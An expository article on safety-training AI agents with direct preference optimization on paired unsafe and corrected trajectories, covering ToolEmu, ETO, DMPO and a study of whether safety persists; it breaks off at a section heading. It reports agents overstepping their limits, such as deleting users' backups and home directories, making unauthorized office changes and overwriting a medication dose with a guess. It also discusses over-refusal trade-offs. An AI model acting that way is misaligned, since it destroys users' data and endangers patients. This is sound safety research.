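# Training AI agents on pairs of unsafe and corrected trajectories

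## Agents, risky steps and learning from preferences

Training on paired trajectories is a method for making AI agents safer. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out tasks through software tools by running commands, editing files, sending email or changing database records. The trainer collects two versions of the same task, one in which the agent did something risky and one without the risky behavior, and adjusts the model to make the second more probable relative to the first. A common way to do this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023 and tested on summaries and chat answers.

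### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. It reads some text and writes an action; software executes the action and returns the result as more text; then the agent acts again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described this loop in a notation that is still convenient. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where

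$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The *history*, or prefix, $c_t$ lists everything the agent has seen and done before the step. The *policy* $\pi$ is the model viewed as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history. Yao and colleagues also let the model write thoughts between its actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the history and so affects what comes next. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its thoughts, actions and results.

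The policy produces only part of a trajectory, since the observations come from the environment. Each action also affects every later history. If an agent deletes a folder at step 2, the disk is different at step 3, and a better choice at that point may not restore the folder.

ToolEmu is a safety benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, as described in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). The agent gets an instruction and a list of tools, then picks a tool and an input for it. A second language model simulates the tool by making up a plausible result. This loop repeats until the agent writes "Final Answer". A third model then reads the trajectory and gives it separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness, using a list of potential risks that the agent never sees.

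In one of these tasks, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete some files and free as much space as possible. The agent might list the folders, delete a large one that holds backups, and report success. There are at least three ways to correct this. After seeing the same listing, the agent could refuse to delete anything, ask the user whether the backups still matter, or delete only a cache that programs will rebuild. All three spare the backups, but some help the user more than others. According to Plaut, a total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness on ToolEmu, offering the user clear options scores 3 and 2, and gathering information and then acting safely scores 3 on both. Doing the task directly but unsafely typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

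### Finished, and still unsafe

The agent gets that last score because the disk has more free space, which is what the user asked for. A test that checks only the end result would pass the agent.

Identifying what went wrong requires a definition of an unsafe action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, uses a definition that a program can check. For each task, the designers list the changes the user has authorized. Apart from a few bookkeeping entries, any other change the agent makes counts as a violation, even if it does little harm. If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it also cancels the series, the second cancellation is unsafe by this definition.

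The disk-space request is harder because the user authorized deletions and set no limit. Plaut classifies it under "implicit assumptions" because the agent should infer that important files are off limits. The working definition of an unsafe action therefore covers any action that goes beyond what the user authorized or puts at risk something the user would evidently want to keep. Applying the second criterion takes judgment, so ToolEmu uses a language model as its evaluator, while the office benchmark can use a fixed program.

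*Task Success Is Not Enough* found that agents reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs by 11 models, and that 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorized change. The 12.8% is inflated by 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask. On these, the checker counts the goal as met whatever the agent does and counts any change as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorized change falls to 4.1%. Success rates were also a poor guide to which model was safer. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but 23.9% of DeepSeek's runs included an unauthorized change, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5.4's.

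Newer models have not improved steadily on this point. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. It also reported that the later GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

An agent can complete a task unsafely, so it helps to record both success and safety for every run. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, sorts runs into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completes without violating a safety condition. An agent scores zero if it always refuses or if it violates a safety condition in every task it completes. A success rate alone can hide unsafe behavior. On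 the tasks for embodied agents in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested, but 40.99% of its runs were both successful and unsafe.

Agents also delete users' files in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked users' files, and 39% of them were deletions. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. One case from August 2026 resembles the disk-space example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files, and a test of the script deleted his data folder and a week's work, 700 GB in all. OpenAI has also confirmed that its model wiped home directories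 in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

Both of those accidents seem to have come from a mishandled variable in a command. The agent in the disk-space example made a different mistake, because it knew which folder it was deleting and chose badly. A pair that teaches an agent to spare backups might not help an agent that has the wrong path in a variable, so it matters which mistakes the training data includes.

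### Training on good examples alone

The simplest remedy is to show the model what it should have done. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a history $x$ and a good output $y_w$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples and log for the natural logarithm. A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the agent asks about the backups with probability 0.1, the loss on that example is 2.30. At probability 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at certainty 0.

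The safety of SFT depends on its examples. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models for their question-answering tasks, they used 3,000 trajectories that had ended in a correct answer. That filter is sensible for answering questions, but in the disk-space task it would keep the attempt that included deleting the backups, since that attempt also ended in success. The model would then learn to repeat the deletion, so training for safety with SFT requires a separate check for unsafe steps.

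The loss also contains no bad examples. Probabilities sum to one, so when asking becomes more probable, at least one other action must become less probable. In a simplified model with a short list of possible actions and an adjustable score for each, a training step lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. If the agent's habit was to delete the backups, the score for that action falls. But the score for clearing the cache also falls, and nothing in the data marks clearing the cache as the better of the two.

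### Direct preference optimization

DPO puts the bad example into the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the trainer first fits a reward function $r(x,y)$ to people's comparisons of outputs, and then searches for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

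Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero if they have not moved. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the search could drift to strange outputs on which the fitted reward is wrong.

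This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one output over another by about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.05$.

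Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the equation inside out and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the *implicit reward*: how much more probable the policy makes an output than the reference model did, on a log scale, times $\beta$. The second term is the same for every output that follows $x$. Now take the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in reward counts, so $Z(x)$ cancels. (It cancels because both outputs follow the same $x$. Two actions from two different histories would each bring their own $Z$.) What remains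 is a loss that needs no separate reward function and no search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\ell_\theta(y_l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to output $y$ after $x$. The *margin* $m$ is the change in the preferred output's log-probability since the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected output. (Some definitions of the margin include the factor $\beta$.) When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so for every pair and every $\beta$ the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. A run that starts with a different loss probably has a bug, or a reference model that differs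 from the model in training.

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. The upward push is the same as in SFT, but here both pushes are scaled by the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

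| Margin $m$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. The two right-hand columns also show the effect of $\beta$ when the penalty no longer appears explicitly. With the smaller value, the weight shrinks more slowly, so training keeps increasing the margin between the two outputs for longer. Plaut gives 0.1 as the usual default and says lower values let the model move further from its starting point. But the weight never quite reaches zero, so no finite margin minimizes the loss if the data always mark the same output as better, as they do when a trainer pairs an unsafe action with its correction.

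It also matters who wrote the outputs, because training an agent against an action it would almost never take changes little in what it does. Data are *on-policy* if the model in training produced them, and *off-policy* if they came from another model or a human writer. In the standard recipe, people compare two outputs sampled from the reference model, so the data start on-policy and become a little less so with every update. If an agent chose a deletion and a stronger model wrote the correction, only the deletion is on-policy. For data from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running a round of SFT on the preferred outputs to bring the reference model closer to the data. Their experiments covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so evidence on agents has to come from later work.

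The margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the agent still prefers the unsafe action. Suppose the reference model deletes the backups with probability 0.6, asks the user with probability 0.1, and does something else with probability 0.3. After some training, the agent deletes with probability 0.5 and asks with probability 0.2. The margin is now $\log 2.4$, or about 0.88, and the loss has gone down, but the agent is still two and a half times as likely to delete as to ask. The two actions become equally likely when the margin reaches $\log 6$, or about 1.79.

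The margin also does not fix the probability of either action. Suppose training had instead cut deletion to 0.125 and asking to 0.05. The margin is again $\log 2.4$ and the loss is the same, but the agent now asks half as often as before, and the remaining 0.825 is on actions outside the pair. Some of those could be worse than deleting the backups. The reference model enters the loss only through its probabilities for these two outputs, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicitly building in the KL penalty. DPO therefore constrains only how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, and in practice the safe action can lose probability during training.

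The derivation doesn't specify what $x$ and $y$ are. In the disk-space example, $x$ can be the history up to the folder listing and $y$ the single action that follows it. Or $x$ can be the user's request alone and $y$ everything the agent does afterward, including its final report.

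## Comparing complete attempts at a task

If $x$ is the user's request and $y$ is everything the agent does afterward, DPO trains on *whole-trajectory pairs*, each consisting of two complete attempts at the same task, one preferred to the other. The attempts may differ at every step, and training only requires knowing which one ended better. Song, Yin and colleagues introduced this way of training agents in *Trial and Error* (2024), calling it exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They wanted to make agents more capable, and their experiments did not involve safety.

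### Learning from failed attempts

ETO needs a set of tasks, an environment that gives each finished attempt a reward from 0 to 1, and an expert trajectory for each task. Song and colleagues got theirs from human annotators, GPT-4 and a search program. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the expert trajectories with SFT. This produces the base agent.
2. Let the base agent attempt every training task once, and record the final reward.
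3. Pair each attempt with the expert's attempt at the same task. The one with the higher reward becomes the preferred half. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
4. Train the agent on the pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of the base agent as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 2 with the improved agent, which also becomes the new reference model.

The imitation in step 1 was necessary. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Song and colleagues skipped it and trained an untuned Llama-2-7B model on pairs of its own attempts. The model's average reward, on a scale of 100, fell from 17.9 to 12.5. When they instead began with SFT on the model's own successful attempts, the reward rose to 48.4, and ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

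The main experiments used the same model on WebShop, ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments in a text-based world) and ALFWorld (household chores, also in text). Expert attempts averaged about 5 steps in WebShop, 14 in ScienceWorld and 10 in ALFWorld. The "unseen" tests contain variations absent from training, such as boiling lead when the training task was to boil water.

| Average reward | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
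|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the agent's own successes to the expert data and repeats SFT. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that maximizes the reward directly. ETO outperformed both methods in every test, and it also outperformed the best of ten attempts by the SFT agent. It scored 4.3 to 12.0 points higher than SFT.

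The scores in the table come from two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. A third round lowered performance on the first two benchmarks, and on ALFWorld the agent performed worse after the second and third rounds than the SFT agent it had started from. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert attempts.

Later researchers have used ETO as a baseline, with mixed results. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, ran it on three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, and it beat plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, it raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.1% to 85.3%. But SFT on the same trajectories rewritten in several tool-call formats reached 83.4%, so plain SFT was a weak point of comparison there. ETO did worse than plain SFT only with the 9-billion-parameter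 model on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. It succeeded on 20.9% of these tasks, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three training runs, compared with 21.7% for SFT. Chen and Yuille attribute this spread to the high variance of learning from full trajectories, although ETO's results varied far less in their other tests.

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai et al., 2025) reports a worse result for ETO. With Llama 3 8B, ETO's win rate on a large WebShop dataset was 42.0%, against 46.4% for SFT on the successful expert trajectories. ETO also trailed SFT on a smaller WebShop dataset (37.8% against 39.6%) and on ScienceWorld (57.5% against 61.0%). The conditions were harder than in the original ETO experiments because GPT-4, the WebShop expert, solved only about 35% of the training tasks, and the ScienceWorld agent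 could not teleport between rooms. ETO's advantage over SFT therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model, the tasks and the expert.

### One weight for every step

The loss has the same form as before, but the margin is now a sum over steps. Write $\Delta_t$ for the change in an action's log-probability since the reference model:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid c_t).$$

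For a preferred attempt of $T_w$ steps and a rejected one of $T_l$ steps,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \Delta_t^{w} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \Delta_t^{l}.$$

Each $\Delta_t$ is a sum over the tokens the agent wrote at that step, including its thoughts. The model still reads the tool results in the history, but the trainer masks them so that their tokens add nothing to the loss. The environment's probability of returning a given result is the same whichever model acts, so it drops out of the comparison. Without the mask, DPO would train the model to predict the tool results in preferred attempts and to mispredict those in rejected ones.

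*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the mask on agents that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Across four models, the masked version scored 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 1.2 to 2.4 points higher on the harder MATH set.

The gradient shows what happens to each step:

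$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid c_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid c_t^l)\Big].$$

The formula applies the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, to every action in both attempts, so it does not distinguish a harmful step from the harmless ones around it.

Two attempts at the disk-space task might each take 20 steps. In the rejected attempt, the agent deletes the backups at step 14. In the other 19 steps, it harmlessly lists folders, measures them and clears caches. The preferred attempt has no unsafe step. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of the 40 actions has a weight of 0.05 at the start of training. Training pushes the probabilities of the 20 preferred actions up and those of the 20 rejected actions down, so the deletion gets one twentieth of the downward push and the harmless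 steps get the rest.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every preferred action by 0.5 and lowered that of every rejected action by 0.5. The margin is $40 \times 0.5 = 20$. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, and $\sigma(-\beta m)$ from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair now has less than a quarter of its original influence. Yet the deletion's probability is still $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, times its original value. If the agent used to delete the backups 60% of the time at that point in the task, it still does so 36% of the time.

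Real changes would be less even. In the simplified model with one adjustable score per action, the change in an action's score is also proportional to one minus its probability, so the score of a routine step that the agent takes 95% of the time changes less than the score of a deletion it chooses 60% of the time. If both attempts open with the same action, the two changes to its score cancel. But once the attempts diverge, their histories differ, so the effect of listing a folder in one no longer exactly offsets the effect of listing it in the other.

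A large dataset helps somewhat. Harmless steps appear in both preferred and rejected attempts, while deletions of backups appear mainly in rejected ones, so training on many pairs should mostly discourage the deletions. It will also discourage anything that usually accompanies them. If the agent tends to check the size of the backup folder before deleting it, training discourages that check too, even though the agent would need that information to ask the user a sensible question.

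ETO treats a failed attempt as if the agent had gone wrong from the first step, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. Lan and colleagues found direct evidence that failed attempts contain useful work. They placed their agent partway through GPT-4's failed shopping attempts and let it continue. It completed some tasks it couldn't solve from the beginning, so GPT-4's earlier actions must have helped, for instance by moving to the next page when every product on the first was too expensive. SFT that included these helpful stretches succeeded on 58.4% of tasks on the large WebShop dataset, compared with 42.0% for ETO. Some of that gap comes from extra exploration, because their method ran six simulations per task in each round and ETO ran one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with six simulations reached 53.6%.

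### Luck and the normalizing term

Extending the single-reply derivation to many steps also raises a mathematical difficulty. The derivation assumes that the model can make any high-reward output more probable, but a whole attempt includes tool results, which the agent doesn't control. The agent can become more likely to ask the user a question, but it can't make the user more likely to answer promptly. In a random environment, the ideal distribution over attempts may therefore be one that no agent could produce.

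Xiong and colleagues worked out what is left over. Let $V(c)$ be the value of a history: the expected reward from there on under the best policy, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward of a complete attempt $\tau$ is then

$$r(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid c_t)} + V(c_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(c_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_{t+1}) \mid c_t, a_t\big] \Big).$$

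The sum of log-ratios is the implicit reward from the single-reply case, summed over steps. $V(c_1)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels between the two attempts because both start from the same request. The last sum measures how much better or worse each tool result left the agent than expected after that action. If the same action in the same history always produces the same result, this sum is zero and the multi-step loss is correct as written.

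A Python interpreter usually meets that condition, but a human user or a second language model does not, and Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is then biased. Suppose an agent asks whether the backups matter, gets no reply and fails the task, while in another attempt it guesses which files to delete and happens to be right. An outcome label favors the guess, so training makes asking less likely, even if asking works better on average. Collecting more pairs may not remove the error, because outcome labels tend to favor the luckier attempt.

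The obvious fix is to train a second network to estimate $V$ and use the estimate to correct the margin for luck. Xiong and colleagues leave this to future work and remark that it would make DPO less distinct from classical reinforcement learning. DPO was attractive mainly because it avoided extra components like this second network.

### A loss designed for many steps

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the normalizing term. Each step has its own $Z(c_t)$, and two attempts pass through different histories, so these terms need not cancel between them. (In the derivation by Xiong and colleagues, they cancel along each attempt as long as tool results are deterministic, so the objection has most force in random environments.)

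Their remedy, DMPO, replaces ordinary DPO's penalty on changes in action probabilities at each history with a penalty on changes in the *occupancy measure*. This measure records how often the agent reaches each combination of history and action, with later steps discounted. It is a single distribution for the whole task, so its $Z$ is the same at every step.

Length still causes trouble, because an attempt of 20 steps contributes 20 copies of $\log Z$ and an attempt of 8 steps contributes only 8. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's total reward by its discounted length. That leaves one copy on each side, and the two cancel. The new margin is

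$$m = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \phi(t, T_w)\,\Delta_t^{w} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \phi(t, T_l)\,\Delta_t^{l}, \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1} - \gamma^{T}}{1 - \gamma^{T}},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Early steps get more weight because an early action affects the chance of reaching everything that comes after it.

For an agent that deletes backups, this weighting can make the credit problem worse. In a 20-step attempt with $\gamma = 0.9$, step 1 has weight 1 and the deletion at step 14 has weight 0.15. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the deletion's weight rises only to 0.35. The weighting makes sense if an attempt goes wrong early and the later steps are mostly noise, but it fits poorly when an agent looks around carefully and then does something irreversible.

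Shi and colleagues tested the noisy case, using rejected attempts full of repeated actions and meaningless words. DMPO beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons, which used two 7-billion-parameter models and the same three benchmarks as ETO. Most differences were small, with a largest gain of 0.025 and a largest loss of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. DMPO's clearest advantage was that its performance on ScienceWorld held up as the rejected attempts got longer, while DPO's dropped quickly. With cleaner rejected attempts, DMPO scored 0.724 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks against ETO's 0.685, but the two were within 0.006 of each other on WebShop and the unseen tasks.

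The theory also has a gap. An agent can't reach step 10 of an attempt more often than step 9, so some of the occupancy measures the formula treats as ideal are impossible. Shi and colleagues accept this and call DMPO a good approximation. They add that, in general, no loss can optimize the goal exactly in changing, multi-step environments.

### The case for complete attempts

Despite these problems, whole-trajectory pairs are practical because the trainer needs only an outcome label and doesn't have to find the step where things went wrong or restore the environment to that point. Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 attempts at each problem and used little more than a check of the final answer. Over three rounds, one 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 percentage points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on MATH, reaching 51.2%. The check couldn't rank two correct attempts, and some attempts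 reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They removed attempts in which the code had failed but the model had still given the correct answer.

Labels for single steps can also be unreliable. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparing whole trajectories gives a stable signal but blurs which step deserves the credit, while step-level comparisons are precise but noisy when the trainer can run only a few trial continuations from each step. When Song and colleagues compared single actions instead of whole attempts on WebShop, the score fell from 67.4 to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ brought it back to 62.8, just under the SFT agent's 63.1. They had judged each action by the final reward of the attempt that followed it, which they suspect is too inaccurate. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against labelling steps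 this way than against step-level training in general.

Some preferences are about a sequence of actions. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compares entire conversations to account for the long-term consequences of actions. In the disk-space task, an agent that waits and raises its doubts in one question may be better than an agent that interrupts the user five times, even if each of the five questions was reasonable. The order of actions can also matter. Copying the backups elsewhere, checking the copy and then deleting the originals may be fine, but running the same commands with the deletion before the check is reckless. Someone who compares the finished attempts can express both preferences without tracing them to a particular step. Gao and colleagues keep the whole-trajectory loss for its stability and add losses for single steps and for groups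 of related steps, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple.

Comparing attempts can teach safety only if the outcome label accounts for unsafe steps as well as success. SFT likewise needs a separate check for unsafe steps. ETO ranks attempts by task reward alone, so it could prefer an attempt that deleted the backups because doing so freed more space. If both attempts received the maximum reward, ETO would discard the pair.

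## Safety preferences over complete attempts

Plaut trained agents on whole-trajectory pairs with labels for both safety and helpfulness. To get the pairs, Plaut ran 27 language models on all 144 ToolEmu tasks and collected 3,888 trajectories. Two of those models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, then scored every trajectory for safety and helpfulness.

ToolEmu's original helpfulness prompt more or less asked whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut cut the references to safety. Afterward the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data, with an $R^2$ of 0.01. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for.)

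Within each task, Plaut compared every trajectory with every other and kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Depending on the evaluator, this gave 11,073 or 13,380 pairs for safety and 10,151 or 12,889 for helpfulness. For a third dataset, Plaut ranked trajectories by the average of the two scores, which gave only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs.

Plaut then ran DPO on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using pairs from 72 tasks and testing on the other 72. The evaluator that labeled a model's training pairs never scored that model's tests, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks. The data were mostly off-policy, since 27 models generated the trajectories and at most one of them was the model being trained. Mistral NeMo 12B generated none of the trajectories, and its results resembled those of the other three models.

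### Safety gains that lasted

The open models started out unsafe, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become reckless after helpfulness training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. Because the models were already unsafe, Plaut trained them for safety first and helpfulness second, and also tried the reverse order.

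| Training ($\beta = 0.05$) | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Average of both scores | 2.13 | 1.67 |

These are averages over the four models, both evaluators and three random splits of the tasks. With $\beta = 0.1$ the pattern was the same and most of the shifts were smaller.

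Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives with

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S, H$ for the first followed by the second. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means that it had no effect. The numbers in the table give $0.76/0.91$, or 0.84, and Plaut reports an average of 84% for both values of $\beta$. The two evaluators differ here. On Qwen 3 32B's scores essentially all of the gain survived, while on GPT-5 mini's about 70% did.

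Helpfulness did not last in the same way when safety training came second. The corresponding figure was 11% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 4% at $\beta = 0.1$, and both confidence intervals include zero.

One task shows how the agents' behavior changed. A user says that a patient needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B tried to submit an update without naming a document, and the tool returned an error. The agent then listed the patient's records, found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day, and overwrote it with a guessed dose of 1,500 mg twice a day. This attempt scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

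After safety training, the same model noticed that the request gave no dose and asked the user to confirm the amount and the drug. This attempt scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, though Plaut thinks the 2 may be slightly generous. The agent had also written a call to look up the patient's details, but it put its question under "Final Answer" in the same turn, which ended the run before the call could execute, so it asked without having read anything. In the earlier run, the records showed that someone had already doubled the dose two days before, which a careful agent would raise with the user. Whole-trajectory DPO can discourage harmless steps such as this lookup, but one example can't establish that it did so here.

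### Why the agents became less helpful

Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. The changes from the original models fell close to a straight line ($R^2$ = 0.77), and even training on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores produced a result on that line. The trade-off isn't inherent to ToolEmu, though, since GPT-5.1, one of the models used to produce the training data, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness.

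Plaut leaves the cause open but suggests it could be a general limitation of DPO, a lack of data, or a fundamental interaction between the two goals. Data was scarcest for the combined objective, which had between a fifth and a third as many pairs as the others. Plaut attributes this to how few models were both safe and helpful, and partly compensated by training for three passes over the combined data instead of one.

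But the rule for selecting pairs limits what the model can learn from those data. The two attempts' averages must differ by at least 2, and neither can exceed 3, so the rejected attempt must average 1 or less. An unsafe attempt that completes the task gets 3 for helpfulness, so it averages at least 1.5, as does a total refusal that gets 3 for safety. Neither can be the rejected attempt in a combined pair. The model therefore never saw a careful, complete attempt preferred to a reckless success or a needless refusal, and collecting more pairs under the same rule would not have changed that. A better test would keep pairs in which one attempt scores higher on one measure and no lower on the other.

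The same rule may help explain why safety persisted. An unsafe completion typically scores at least 2 points lower for safety than an attempt that offers the user clear options, but only 1 point higher for helpfulness. The two attempts therefore form a safety pair that favors asking, but not a helpfulness pair. Safety training could push the models from acting toward asking, and helpfulness training had few pairs that favored acting.

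Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but hasn't ruled it out. The table provides some evidence that it was. Helpfulness training alone didn't change average helpfulness, and Llama 3.1 8B became less helpful according to both evaluators. The models had room to improve, since GPT-5.1 scored about 0.3 higher than the untrained models' average. Training that can't make an ordinary model more helpful is a weak test of whether safety survives. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a less likely explanation, because the first round of training had the same penalty and still changed the models substantially. The 84% is best taken as persistence through this particular helpfulness training, on one benchmark with simulated tools.

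A different experiment on the same 144 tasks found almost no trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) did no training and instead told 12 models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. But the two helpfulness scales are probably not comparable. Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.78 in that experiment and at 2.25 when Qwen 3 32B scored it for Plaut. If a helpfulness score already penalizes unsafe completions, quitting instead of completing a task unsafely lowers the score less. The instruction also did little for some of the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell from 0.45 to 0.41, whereas DPO raised the same model's safety by more than a point on Plaut's scale.

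### Early refusal and late abort

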